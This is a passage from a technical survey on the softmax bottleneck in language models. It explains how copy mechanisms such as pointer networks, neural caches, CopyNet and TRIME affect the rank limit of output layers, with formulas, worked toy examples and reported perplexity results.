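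*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces separate token embeddings with short codes, such as 12, 40, 56. Each of several hash functions assigns a token to one of a fixed number of buckets, and the bucket numbers form its code. The output head predicts the code one number at a time with a softmax over the buckets, updating the hidden state between steps with a small nonlinear network. A token's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the numbers in its code, up to a constant that depends on the context. According to Xue and colleagues, this raises the rank limit from d to H × d, where H is the number of hash functions, as long as there are enough buckets. For their model with 3 billion parameters, that means a limit of 8,192 instead of 2,048.

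On LAMBADA, a test that requires reading the whole passage, this model predicted the last word correctly in 37.26% of passages, compared with 28.64% for a standard transformer. Xue and colleagues attribute most of the gain to easing the softmax bottleneck, but their evidence is limited. They trained each model only once, and the standard model did worse with 3 billion parameters than with 1 billion (30.41%), which suggests a weak baseline. At 100 million parameters, a standard model with four more layers beat the hashed one, 19.64% to 18.79%.

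Besides changing the rank, the design replaces the input embeddings and makes tokens share parameters, which might help with rare words. Any new head also changes the gradients that reach the network, and Godey and Artzi see the main harm in those gradients. Xue and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of rank when they compare bucket counts in their 1-billion-parameter model. By their formula, going from 4,096 to 16,384 buckets doubles the rank limit. With that change, accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 30.27% to 30.91%.

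## How a model can copy from its context

The heads described so far compute probabilities from learned tables that are the same for every context. A copy mechanism adds a second source of probability, which favours tokens because they occur in the context. Researchers developed the main designs for recurrent networks in 2016 and 2017, mostly to improve predictions of rare and unknown words. This was before Yang and colleagues described the softmax bottleneck.

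### From positions to tokens

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, trained recurrent networks on geometric problems whose answers are points from the input, such as listing the corners of a convex hull. A fixed table W doesn't suit this task, because the number of possible answers changes with the number of points. Their network scores every input position, applies a softmax to the scores and uses the result as its output distribution. With 50 points, it found the exact hull in 72.6% of cases. A network that used the same kind of attention only to average the input states into one vector did so in 38.9%.

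A language model needs probabilities for tokens, not positions. If position τ has weight α<sub>τ</sub> and stands for the token y<sub>τ</sub>, the copy distribution adds up the weights of all positions that stand for the same token:

$$p_{copy}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\ y_\tau = v} \alpha_\tau, \qquad \alpha_\tau = \frac{\exp(s_\tau)}{\sum_{\rho} \exp(s_{\rho})}$$

where s<sub>τ</sub> is the score of position τ. Take the context "a b a c", with one token per letter, and suppose that the four positions have weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If each position stands for its own token, *a* gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, *b* gets 0.2 and *c* gets 0.1. All other tokens in the vocabulary get zero.

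Summing the weights also simplifies training. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an article that mentions President Obama in two sentences. If the next word is *Obama*, the loss depends only on the total weight of the two positions, so the training data don't need to specify which one to copy.

### Own token or next token

The hidden state after the network has read the token x<sub>τ</sub> is h<sub>τ</sub>, and the current hidden state is h<sub>t</sub>. A pointer uses h<sub>τ</sub> to represent x<sub>τ</sub>, the token the network had just read when it produced h<sub>τ</sub>, while a neural cache uses it to represent the next token, x<sub>τ+1</sub>.

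For "a b a c", a cache stores *a* → *b*, *b* → *a* and *a* → *c*. It leaves out the fourth position, which has no next token yet. If the other three positions keep their scores, their weights become 0.333, 0.222 and 0.444, which are the probabilities of *b*, *a* and *c*. With the same scores, the pointer gives *a* the highest probability, while the cache gives *c* the highest.

A model has less to learn with a cache than with a pointer. A recurrent language model already learns hidden states that predict the next token, and similar states should precede similar tokens, so a cache can compare two states directly. A pointer has to match the current prediction with a state that stands for a token already read, which requires a learned transformation. Merity and colleagues give another reason for the transformation. A pointer includes the current position, because the latest word may be repeated.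 Without the transformation, the score for that position would be the dot product of the current hidden state h<sub>t</sub> with itself, which is its squared length and would bias the pointer strongly towards the latest word.

Zhong et al. and Wan et al. both use a different numbering, in which h<sub>i</sub> is the state that predicts x<sub>i</sub>. Their memory of pairs (h<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>) is therefore a cache, although it is written like a pointer's.

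### Averaging probabilities

Since p<sub>copy</sub> is zero for every token outside the context, models of ordinary text combine it with the softmax head. The simplest way is a weighted average with a gate g, the copy mechanism's share of the probability:

$$p(v) = (1-g)\,p_{head}(v) + g\,p_{copy}(v)$$

Suppose the head gives *a*, *b*, *c* and a fourth token *f* probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Mixing these with the pointer's copy distribution at g = 0.5 gives *a* a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each.

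The neural cache uses a constant gate. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, define it by

$$p_{copy}(v) \propto \sum_{\tau<t:\ x_{\tau+1}=v} \exp(\theta\, h_t \cdot h_\tau)$$

where ∝ means that dividing by the total over all tokens gives the probabilities. The number θ controls how sharply the cache prefers similar states. With θ = 0 every stored token counts equally, so the probabilities are just the word frequencies in the cache. Speech recognition researchers had used caches of that kind since the late 1980s.

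A constant gate gives copying the same weight in every context, whether or not copying helps. When Grave and colleagues tested the cache on LAMBADA, it reduced perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on the development set, where more than 83% of the passages already contain the word to be predicted. On a control set where only 14% do, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. Grave and colleagues suggested making the gate depend on the hidden state.

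The pointer sentinel mixture of Merity and colleagues has such a gate. The network first computes a query q = tanh(Qh<sub>t</sub> + b) with a learned matrix Q and vector b. Each of the last L positions gets the score s<sub>τ</sub> = q · h<sub>τ</sub>. A learned vector u, the sentinel, gets the score q · u and competes with the positions in one softmax. The sentinel's weight is the head's share:

$$1 - g = \frac{\exp(q\cdot u)}{\exp(q\cdot u) + \sum_{\tau} \exp(q \cdot h_\tau)}$$

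In the example above, the sentinel would have weight 0.5 and the four positions 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. Merity and colleagues put the gate inside the pointer because a recurrent network can't reliably track which words are still among the last L. The sentinel's weight falls automatically when one of those words matches well.

The pointer-generator of See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, summarizes news articles with two recurrent networks. An encoder reads the article and a decoder writes the summary. Here h<sub>τ</sub> is an encoder state and h<sub>t</sub> the decoder's current state. The decoder already used attention over the article, with the scores

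$$s_\tau = r \cdot \tanh(A h_\tau + B h_t + b)$$

and See and colleagues reused the attention weights as the copy distribution. They added only a gate:

$$1 - g = \sigma(m_1 \cdot c_t + m_2 \cdot h_t + m_3 \cdot e_t + b')$$

where σ is the sigmoid, c<sub>t</sub> is the average of the encoder states under the attention weights, e<sub>t</sub> is the vector of the decoder's latest input word, and the other symbols are learned. The gate has 1,153 parameters in a model of 21.5 million.

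### Adding exponentials or logits

CopyNet, which Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, built for summaries and dialogue, has no separate gate. Its vocabulary words and positions share one softmax:

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\exp(w_v\cdot h_t) + \sum_{\tau:\ x_\tau = v} \exp(s_\tau)\Big), \qquad s_\tau = \tanh(C h_\tau)\cdot h_t$$

C is a learned matrix, and Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all vocabulary words and all positions. As in the pointer-generator, each stored state comes from an encoder and represents the word at its own position. After copying a word, CopyNet also feeds that word's encoder state into the decoder, so that the next step can copy the following word of the same phrase.

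Adding exponentials is equivalent to averaging probabilities with an implied gate:

$$g = \frac{\sum_\tau \exp(s_\tau)}{Z}$$

In the earlier example, suppose the head's exponentials for *a*, *b*, *c* and *f* are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those of the four positions are 3, 2, 4 and 1. The total is 20, and *a* gets (1 + 3 + 4)/20 = 0.4, as before. But the implied gate depends on the length of the context. If the context were "a b a c a b a c", with the same scores in each half, g would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 and the probability of *a* from 0.4 to 0.5. The sentinel's gate also depends on context length. See and colleagues preferred an explicit gate because it can raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once.

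Grave and colleagues also tried a shared softmax for the cache, adding a constant to each cache score to control the cache's total weight. On the Penn Treebank validation text, the shared softmax reduced perplexity from 86.9 to 74.9, and the constant gate reduced it to 74.6.

TRIME, the method of Zhong and colleagues, uses almost the same formula as this variant of the cache:

$$p(v) \propto \exp(w_v\cdot h_t) + \sum_{\tau<t:\ x_{\tau+1}=v} \exp\Big(\frac{k_t\cdot k_\tau}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)$$

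This is TRIME's local-memory form. The vector k<sub>t</sub> is the input to the transformer's last feed-forward layer (a small network that processes each position separately). Zhong and colleagues found that k<sub>t</sub> worked better than h<sub>t</sub> for comparing contexts. The main change from the cache is that TRIME uses this formula during training as well as testing.

Chang and colleagues add logits instead. In one of their designs, a token v in the context gets the logit

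$$f_1 \cdot w_v + f_2 \cdot \bar{e}_v$$

where f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are learned projections of hidden states and ē<sub>v</sub> is the average of a third projection over the positions where v occurs. Repeated tokens therefore contribute an average, not a sum. (One of their simpler designs, the context partition, drops the second term.)

Adding a copy score to a token's logit multiplies its exponential, so a negative score can make the token less likely than the head alone would. In the example, if only *a* has a copy score, a score of 2 raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.45, and a score of −2 lowers it to 0.015. Averaging probabilities or adding exponentials can't make *a* less likely relative to *f*. The head makes *a* a quarter as likely as *f*, and copying can only increase that ratio because *f* isn't in the context. These methods therefore help little with the list of sports,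 where the model should avoid words it has just seen.

Godey and Artzi compared the three ways of combining scores in transformers with 135 million parameters, trained from scratch. Perplexity was 16.34 without copying, 15.94 with a sigmoid gate like See and colleagues', 15.88 with a shared softmax like CopyNet's, and 16.19 with Chang and colleagues' pointer, which adds logits. The difference between the sigmoid gate and the shared softmax is little more than the variation between training runs. The pointer result is a less reliable test of adding logits, because Godey and Artzi had to adapt a design meant for models that were already trained.

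### Training the mechanism or attaching it

The neural cache does not change how the network is trained. Grave and colleagues trained a recurrent model, stored its hidden states while it read the test text, and chose θ and the gate on separate validation text. The other designs learn their scores together with the network, using the same loss.

| Design | A stored state stands for | Combination with the head | What sets the copy share | Training |
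|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural cache | the next token | averages probabilities | a constant | attached afterwards |
| Pointer sentinel | its own token | averages probabilities | the sentinel's score | joint |
| Pointer-generator | its own token | averages probabilities | a sigmoid gate | joint |
| CopyNet | its own token | adds exponentials | the scores themselves | joint |
| TRIME | the next token | adds exponentials | the scores themselves | joint |
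| Chang and colleagues' pointer | its own token | adds logits | the scores themselves | joint, from a trained model |

Training a pointer on a recurrent network took a lot of computation because the stored states go out of date whenever the parameters change. Merity and colleagues therefore recomputed the whole window of 100 words after each update. A cache that needs no training can be much larger. On WikiText-2, Grave and colleagues' cache reached a perplexity of 81.6 with 100 words, close to the pointer sentinel's 80.8, and 68.9 with 2,000 words. The gap in these figures comes from the size of the memory, although Wan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that caches outperform pointers.

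One advantage of joint training is that it can change the hidden states to make them easier to compare. In TRIME, the loss rewards similarity between the current state and earlier states that preceded the same token, and the gradient reaches both the current state and the stored ones. If the correct token hasn't occurred in the context, there are no such earlier states, and the loss rewards only a match between the current state and that token's row of W. Zhong and colleagues use the ordinary loss for the first 5% of updates because training was unstable otherwise. They also tried a learned gate like that of the pointer networks, but it worked worse.

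### Unknown words and long gaps

In 2016, language models usually predicted whole words from a fixed list. The standard version of the Penn Treebank keeps the 10,000 most frequent words and replaces all others, 4.8% of the text, with a single unknown-word marker. A model with such a vocabulary can't write a name that isn't on its list, even when the context clearly calls for it. In an example from See and colleagues, the summary of an article about Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, had unknown-word markers in place of his name.

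Copying solves this because a position in the context can hold any word. For a word outside the vocabulary, p<sub>head</sub> is zero and p<sub>copy</sub> supplies all the probability. See and colleagues measured the effect with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap of individual words with a human summary. Their baseline scored 31.33 with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 30.49 with 150,000, so a larger vocabulary did not help. The pointer-generator scored 36.44 with 50,000 words.

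Recurrent networks also had trouble repeating text over long distances. To repeat a name two paragraphs later, the network has to keep it in a hidden state of fixed size until then. Gu and colleagues tested exact copying on strings of random symbols. On a rule that required copying one string of up to 15 symbols, a plain encoder-decoder produced exactly the right output in 3.3% of cases, one with attention in 69.4%, and CopyNet in 93.7%. When the rule required copying two strings, the figures were 0.0%, 2.6% and 77.5%.

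Words repeat often enough in ordinary text for copying to matter. Grave and colleagues note that *tiger* makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers and 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia as a whole, so it is about 750 times as frequent in the article.

The pointer sentinel reduced perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 80.6 to 70.9 and on WikiText-2 from 100.9 to 80.8, with about 5% more parameters. It helped most with rare words, as Merity and colleagues expected, but the model also pointed to common ones, such as *billion* after an earlier sum of money. They suggested that the pointer might help with frequent words by selecting them directly, or by letting gradients flow straight to earlier occurrences, which would improve the network. Godey and Artzi later also used gradients to explain why copying helps.

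Merity and colleagues also describe a problem much like the one in the jester example. If attention gives equal weight to *January* and *March*, the average of their vectors may be closest to *February*, whereas a pointer can only choose between the two words in the text. They attribute the problem to attention averaging the states, while in the jester example it comes from how the rows of W are arranged.

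### After self-attention

Both reasons for copying weakened within a few years. *Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016) already listed smaller units, such as characters, as another solution for unknown words. Current tokenizers follow that approach and can split any name into fragments from the vocabulary. Transformers made long gaps less of a problem, since self-attention reaches every earlier token directly and can learn to copy. Wan et al. and Chang et al. both give this as the reason copy mechanisms became rare.

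The gains from attaching a neural cache to a finished model shrank accordingly:

| Model | Test text | Perplexity without cache | Perplexity with cache | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Grave and colleagues | WikiText-2 | 99.3 | 68.9 | 31% |
| Recurrent, Grave and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 16% |
| Transformer, 247 million parameters, Zhong and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 18.70 | 18.26 | 2.4% |
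| Transformer, 1.7 billion parameters, Godey and Artzi | FineWeb-Edu (web text) | 9.17 | 9.17 | 0% |

The rows differ in more than network type. The two recurrent models have the same design, but the one for WikiText-103 was trained on about 50 times as much text, and its gain was only half as large. In Godey and Artzi's test, the best gate gave the cache no more than 0.2% of the probability.

Later research added memories of text outside the range of self-attention. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, extended the cache from a few thousand recent words to millions of stored states. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, retrieved nearest neighbours from the entire training text of an already trained transformer and reduced its perplexity on WikiText-103 by 2.9 points, to 15.79.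 Zhong and colleagues extended a cache to earlier segments of the document, which lowered perplexity from 25.87 to 23.59 in a transformer that read only 150 tokens at a time. This gain was much larger than in the model that read 3,072 tokens.

Access to more distant tokens doesn't explain all the results, however. Godey and Artzi also tested a transformer whose layers attend only to the last 256 tokens. Adding a cache that covered documents of 2,048 tokens lowered its perplexity only from 9.65 to 9.63, although stacked layers can pass on information from further back than 256 tokens only indirectly. TRIME, which trains a model with a local memory, lowered the 247-million-parameter transformer's perplexity from 18.70 to 17.76, even though self-attention could already attend to every token in that memory. This was more than twice the gain from the attached cache, at the same speed. In 2023,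 Wan and colleagues and Chang and colleagues attributed gains of this kind to the softmax bottleneck.

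## Whether copying lifts the rank limit

The claim that a local memory removes the softmax bottleneck is based on a short mathematical argument by Wan and colleagues. They argue that self-attention can't lift the limit, because its results still pass through h and the fixed table W. A cache compares h with stored hidden states, which differ from context to context, so d no longer bounds the rank of the log-probabilities. The conclusion is correct, but the derivation contains a small error, and a corrected version shows that several of the old constraints remain even with copying.

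### What self-attention loses

Suppose again that the embeddings in the jester's sentence form an exact parallelogram, with *king* at (3, 3), *woman* at (−3, −3), *man* at (3, −3) and *queen* at (−3, 3). A self-attention layer that finds the two candidates, *king* and *woman*, can write the average of their embeddings, (0, 0), into h. If the candidates were *man* and *queen* instead, the average would be the same. The model would then make the same prediction for both sentences, giving each of the four words a probability of 1/4 if all other words are ignored.

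P(king)P(woman) = P(man)P(queen) holds for every h, so the network can't avoid it by choosing a different h. The attention weights differed between the two sentences, but that difference disappears when the layer replaces the words with their weighted average. A copy mechanism computes similar weights but adds each one directly to the probability of its word, which preserves the difference.

### A sum of logits or a sum of exponentials

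Wan and colleagues describe the effect of a cache as a change in the embeddings. Leaving out a scaling factor, their version of the logit of token v is

$$z_v = w_v\cdot h + \sum_{i:\ x_i=v} h_i\cdot h = \Big(w_v + \sum_{i:\ x_i=v} h_i\Big)\cdot h$$

where h<sub>i</sub> is the stored hidden state from which the model predicted the earlier token x<sub>i</sub>. The expression in brackets acts as the embedding of v in this context. Instead of one table W with V rows and d columns, the model has a separate table for each context. The proof of the rank limit needs every row of the log-probability matrix to be a combination of the same d + 1 rows, and with a different table for each context they no longer are.

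However, the cache formula that the same paper uses for its models adds exponentials:

$$z_v = \log\Big(\exp(w_v\cdot h) + \sum_{i:\ x_i=v}\exp(h_i\cdot h)\Big)$$

The two formulas agree only for tokens that do not occur in the context. If the softmax head gives a token a logit of 2 and its single stored state has a score of 2, adding logits gives 4, while the cache gives 2.69. If the stored state has a score of −5, adding logits gives −3, while the cache gives almost exactly 2. The second difference matters more because only adding logits, not adding exponentials, lets a stored state make its token less likely.

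Wan and colleagues justify the step by citing Yang and colleagues' result that a model's logits and log-probabilities have similar ranks. That result also holds for a cache, but the cache's logits are the logarithms in the second formula, and these are not a sum of two matrix products. The derivation is therefore valid for designs that add logits, such as the pointer of Chang and colleagues, but not for the cache. Wan and colleagues also observe that the cache's formula resembles a mixture of softmaxes, which leads to a valid proof for the cache.

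### The logarithm of a sum

A mixture of softmaxes combines several hidden states with one W, while a cache combines one hidden state with two sets of embeddings, the rows of W and the stored states. As a result, neither model's log-probabilities are linear in h.

That alone doesn't prove that the rank can exceed the limit, because a nonlinear formula might still happen to produce low-rank tables, but an example does. Suppose a model has d = 1, the three tokens *tea*, *coffee* and *soup*, and a W filled with zeros, so that the softmax head always gives each token 1/3. The model also has a copy mechanism with a constant gate of 0.7. In three contexts that each repeat a different one of these words, the copy distribution puts all its probability on the repeated word, whatever the scores are.

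| Context | *tea* | *coffee* | *soup* | log-odds of *tea* against *soup* | log-odds of *coffee* against *soup* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tea tea" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.079 | 0 |
| "coffee coffee" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.079 |
| "soup soup" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.079 | −2.079 |

The log-odds have rank 2, so a standard head would need d = 2 to match the table. With V tokens and V such contexts, the log-odds have rank V − 1, the highest possible, and a standard head would need d = V − 1. The model with copying still needs only d = 1, and h can even be the same in every context, because all the information comes from the tokens in the context.

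Wan and colleagues say their argument also holds for long-term and external memories, but for external memories this needs a qualification. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* treats a store built from the training text as one very large output embedding matrix, with many rows for each token. In its experiments the store held nearly 150 million tokens, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers, and took up about 300 gigabytes. The embeddings in such a store do not change with the context, so it can exceed the rank limit only because the model adds up probabilities before taking the logarithm.

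A model can do that without storing any examples. The same study replaced the store with a second table of the same size as W, trained it with the rest of the model frozen, and averaged its predictions with those of the original head. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 21.75 to 20.35. The full store lowered it to 19.10, so the second table recovered just over half of the gain.

The second table in that experiment took its input vector from a different point in the network than the original head did. When both tables used the same hidden state, perplexity fell only to 20.69. Most of that gain came from retraining the table, which reached 20.92 on its own as an ordinary low-rank softmax head. Averaging the two heads, which lifts the rank limit, contributed the remaining 0.23.

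### Embeddings that change with the context

Godey and Artzi name two conditions for the softmax bottleneck: the model selects from a large vocabulary, and its output table stays fixed during generation. Designs that add logits remove the second condition in the way Wan and colleagues describe. In the pointer of Chang and colleagues, the average of a token's stored states serves as its *local embedding*. Two words whose rows in W are far apart can then have similar local embeddings when a sentence presents them as alternatives.

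Chang and colleagues' context partition is simpler and stores no hidden states. It computes two vectors from the current hidden state, one to score the tokens in the context and one to score all others, and both use the ordinary rows of W. This lifts the rank limit. Suppose d = 1, W is filled with ones, and the vector is 2.079 for context tokens and 0 for all others. The exponentials are then 8 for the word in the context and 1 for each of the other two words, which gives exactly the probabilities in the table above. The only information the output layer needs about the context is which tokens occur in it.

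The partition is weaker than the pointer when all the competing words occur in the context. Suppose the jester's sentence follows one in which a king, a queen, a man and a woman enter the room. The partition then scores all four words with the same vector and the same rows of W, so an exact parallelogram again forces P(king)P(woman) = P(man)P(queen). A pointer avoids this because it scores the words by their stored states, which can differ in any way the network has learned. Chang and colleagues point out that the partition has the advantage of still being able to use the similarities between words that W has captured.

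### The jester's sentence with a pointer

In the original sentence, only *king* and *woman* occur in the context. Suppose that the head gives each of the four words 0.25, the gate is 0.8, and the pointer divides its probability evenly between *king* and *woman*. The result is

$$P(king) = P(woman) = 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.45, \qquad P(man) = P(queen) = 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

No softmax head with these embeddings can produce this distribution. The product for *king* and *woman* is 0.2025 and the product for *man* and *queen* is 0.0025, while the parallelogram requires them to be equal, which capped *king* and *woman* at 1/4 each. If the true probabilities are 1/2 each, the perplexity at this position falls from 4 to 2.22, close to the minimum of 2. (The four embeddings lie in a plane, so if d is larger than 2, h has other coordinates that can set the pointer's scores without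 affecting these four logits.)

The other ways of combining scores can produce the same four probabilities. If the head's exponentials are 1 for each word, a design that adds exponentials needs copy scores of 2.08 for *king* and *woman*, which raise their exponentials to 9. A design that adds logits needs copy scores of 2.20, which move the effective embeddings of the two words off the parallelogram. The earlier calculation for rough parallelograms showed that giving each of them a probability of 0.45 requires a mismatch ε with h · ε of about 4.4, which is the sum of the two copy scores. The mismatch now comes from the stored states of this sentence, so W can keep the parallelogram for contexts where it is useful.

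The pointer also has to find the right words. With one token per word and one for the comma, the context has 18 positions. For *king* and *woman* to receive 98% of the pointer's probability, their scores must be about 6 higher than those of the 16 other positions. The algebra doesn't guarantee that training produces such scores. Wan and colleagues examined the caches of existing models on a similar sentence and found high probabilities for irrelevant words such as *to* and *jester*.

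### Tokens that are not in the context

Copying changes nothing about the tokens that do not occur in the context, except for their total share. If v is such a token, its copy probability is zero, and

$$\log p(v) = w_v\cdot h - \log\sum_u \exp(w_u\cdot h) + \log(1-g)$$

The last two terms are the same for all tokens absent from the context, so the log-odds of any two such tokens are (w<sub>u</sub> − w<sub>v</sub>) · h, as in a standard head. Designs that add exponentials or logits change only the shared terms. Therefore, for any set of contexts and any set of tokens that occur in none of them, the table of log-probabilities still has rank at most d + 1.

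Copying does not remove any of the constraints on tokens that are absent from the context. Suppose the first half of the jester's sentence is in French, with *roi* and *femme*, and the model has to finish it in English. A pointer can copy the French words but cannot produce *king* or *woman*. If the embeddings form an exact parallelogram and *king* and *woman* are equally likely, each can have a probability of at most (1 − g)/4, which is lower than the 1/4 possible without copying unless the gate is closed. Inflected forms are similarly limited, since a copy mechanism can only repeat the exact token. Chang and colleagues expect smaller gains in languages with richer morphology.

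If the context contains *man* and *queen* but the right answers are *king* and *woman*, copying by averaging probabilities or adding exponentials can only raise the probabilities of the wrong pair. P(king)P(woman), which has to equal P(man)P(queen) without copying, can then be smaller but not larger, so the cap becomes stricter.

The same reasoning applies to tokens whose embeddings lie inside the convex hull of the others. Copying can make such a token the most probable if it has already occurred in the context. In Demeter and colleagues' example, an earlier mention of *America* would let the model complete "the United States of" correctly even if the embedding of *America* lies inside the hull. If the token has not occurred, some token at a corner of the hull is still at least as probable, and copying does not reduce that token's advantage.

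Godey and Artzi say that their copy mechanism relaxes the bottleneck only for tokens in the context. Their models have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a context of at most 4,096, so at least about 92% of the vocabulary is outside the context. Even so, about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the web text on which they trained the models, have already occurred in the preceding 4,096-token context. Copying can't directly help predict the other 40%. Many of the 60% are presumably commas and common words like *the*, which a softmax head predicts well without copying.

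Chang and colleagues give the example "My favorite actor is Ryan", where the next word could be *Reynolds* or *Gosling* and neither has to appear earlier. For such cases they add a reranker partition, which takes the words with the highest logits, for example the top 20, and scores them again with a separate vector. Because the set of words changes with h, the scores are no longer linear in h across the whole vocabulary. Within the set, however, the log-odds are still linear in the new vector, so if *king*, *woman*, *man* and *queen* are all among the top 20, the parallelogram constrains them as before. The method helps only when the unwanted words fall outside the set. Chang and colleagues note that a small set may leave out a likely word and a large one may include unwanted ones, so they use two sets, of 20 and 100 words, in their GPT-2 models.

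### Making a token less likely

In the donut case, where the model continues a list of sports, it has to avoid the sports already listed. Copying designs that average probabilities or add exponentials can only raise a listed sport's probability relative to an unlisted one's, so they do best by copying nothing, which leaves the standard head with all its limits.

A design that adds copy scores to the logits can use negative scores, which removes constraints that the other designs leave in place. In the toy model, *tea* is at (1, 0), *coffee* at (0, 1), *soup* at (−1, 1) and *cocoa* at the centre of their triangle, (0, 2/3). A standard head can never give *cocoa* more than 1/4. With h = (1, 2), the logits of *tea*, *coffee*, *soup* and *cocoa* are 1, 2, 1 and 1.33, and *cocoa* gets 0.228. Now suppose the context is a menu that has already listed the other three, and each of them receives a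 copy score of −2. Their logits fall to −1, 0 and −1, and *cocoa* gets 0.686. It is now the most likely token, although it has not appeared in the context and its embedding and logit have not changed.

The same effect explains how Chang and colleagues' full design avoided the listed sports. It also means that the slip in Wan and colleagues' derivation matters in practice. Their formula with added logits describes a model that could solve the donut case, but the cache they actually use could not.

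### The rank limit of the pointer

A pointer's scores are dot products, like the logits of a softmax head. The stored states take the place of W, with one row per position in the context instead of one per token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model has read a document of T tokens and then makes many predictions about it. The document's stored states stay the same, and each prediction uses a new query of length d. The table of scores, with one row per prediction and one column for each of the T positions, therefore has rank at most d.

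*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun et al., 2020) proves the corresponding result for self-attention, which computes its weights by the same formula. If the queries and keys have at least as many dimensions as the sequence has tokens, and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, some choice of the query and key matrices produces any given table of positive weights. If they have fewer, some tables are impossible. In the paper's example, two tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is a multiple of its vector, so it is always 0. Both of that token's scores are therefore 0 and its weights are always 1/2 and 1/2, so they cannot be 0.75 and 0.25.

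*Nexus* (2025) notes that long chains of reasoning have made sequences longer than the key size very common. It also proves that sufficiently flexible queries and keys can produce any weights whose logarithms have rank at most the key size, while the usual linear ones can fail even at rank 1. Linear queries and keys restrict a pointer less than this suggests, because they are computed from hidden states that come from a whole network and not directly from the tokens.

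A copy distribution over D distinct tokens has D − 1 independent probabilities, and a query of d numbers can set at most d of them independently. Once the context contains more than d + 1 distinct tokens, the pointer can't produce every copy distribution over them. With d + 1 or fewer, it can produce any copy distribution that gives every token a nonzero probability, provided that each token occurs once and the stored states have no special relation to one another. In a model with d = 2,048, a few pages of varied text may be enough to reach the limit.

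In practice the limit seems to do very little harm. Godey and Artzi varied the length of the pointer's queries and keys from 64 to 2,048 in a model with 135 million parameters and d = 576, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Validation perplexity stayed within 0.02 points. Lengths above 576 could not have raised the rank, because the model computes queries and keys from hidden states with 576 numbers. A length of 64 lowers the rank limit by a factor of nine, but this had no visible effect either.

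The earlier results on likely tokens suggest a reason. With 64 numbers and the best possible arrangement of the keys, a pointer could split its probability evenly among any 32 positions. With random keys and 2,048 positions, the rough formula gives about 4 positions. The pointer in the jester's sentence needs 2. In most text, a prediction probably depends on only a few earlier positions.

### Rank and freedom

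As with the mixture of softmaxes, a copy mechanism can raise the rank without letting the model set more numbers independently. A helix is similar, because a single number determines the position on it, but its points span three dimensions. In a given context, the stored states are fixed, and h determines the head's logits, the pointer's query and the gate. The distributions that the model could produce by varying h therefore form a surface of at most d dimensions in a space of V − 1 dimensions. The surface is curved in most designs, but it has no more dimensions than the flat surface of a standard head.

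Comparing contexts with a vector other than h adds freedom only if the output layer uses more than d numbers from the network. TRIME compares contexts using the input to the last feed-forward layer, but that layer computes h from the same input, so the input's d numbers still determine the output. Chang and McCallum add more numbers by combining h with a second vector of the same length, computed from the hidden states of the last three positions in the last three layers. Chang and colleagues use the same extension with their pointer, which gives the output layer 2d numbers.

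Copying does give the model a surface that changes with the context, which a mixture of softmaxes lacks. Chang and McCallum use the words from the jester example to illustrate this limitation. Each hidden state in the mixture is a learned matrix times one common vector. If these matrices are invertible, the position of one hidden state determines the common vector and therefore all the others. A mixture that places its first two hidden states near *woman* and *king* in one context can't place them near *woman* and *knight* in another.

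A pointer can give probability to whichever candidates appear in the context. If the sentence offers a woman and a knight instead of a woman and a king, the position that held *king* holds *knight*. As long as the stored state at that position still marks the word as one of the jester's two options, the same query gives it the same weight, and the probability goes to *knight*. The current hidden state only has to encode how to recognize the candidates, not which words they are.

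Finlayson and colleagues showed that d independent output distributions from a standard model are a basis for all its outputs, so an outsider can reconstruct a complete new distribution from d of its probabilities. This works because all contexts share one flat surface. In a model that copies, the surface would change with the context, so outputs from one set of prompts would not be a basis for the outputs from another. The sharp drop in the singular values of gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs therefore suggests that the model had no copy mechanism, or one whose gate was almost closed on the test prompts.

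Copying brings less variety when many predictions share most of their context, as when a user asks a series of questions about the same long report. The stored states of the report stay the same across questions, so the model again scores the report's words with a fixed table and a query of d numbers. Unlike W, this table is computed as the network reads the report, and it has one row for each position instead of one for each token.

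## Experiments that add copying to pretrained transformers

A pointer can give *king* and *woman* almost half the probability each, even if their embeddings form an exact parallelogram with those of *man* and *queen*. Whether this helps a real model depends on how well training sets the pointer's scores and on how often the standard output layer limited the model's predictions. In 2023, Chang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues tested this by changing the output layer of pretrained transformers such as GPT-2 and then continuing the training.

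### One table, several vectors

The context partition of Chang and colleagues scores tokens in the context with one vector, f<sub>C</sub>, and all other tokens with another, f<sub>V</sub>. The model computes each by multiplying its hidden state by a learned matrix. The logit of token v is

$$z_v = \begin{cases} f_C \cdot w_v & \text{if } v \text{ occurs in the context} \\ f_V \cdot w_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

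In an exact parallelogram, the embeddings of *king* and *woman* have the same sum s as those of *man* and *queen*. If only *king* and *woman* occur in the context, then

$$P(king)\,P(woman) = e^{(f_C - f_V)\cdot s}\,P(man)\,P(queen)$$

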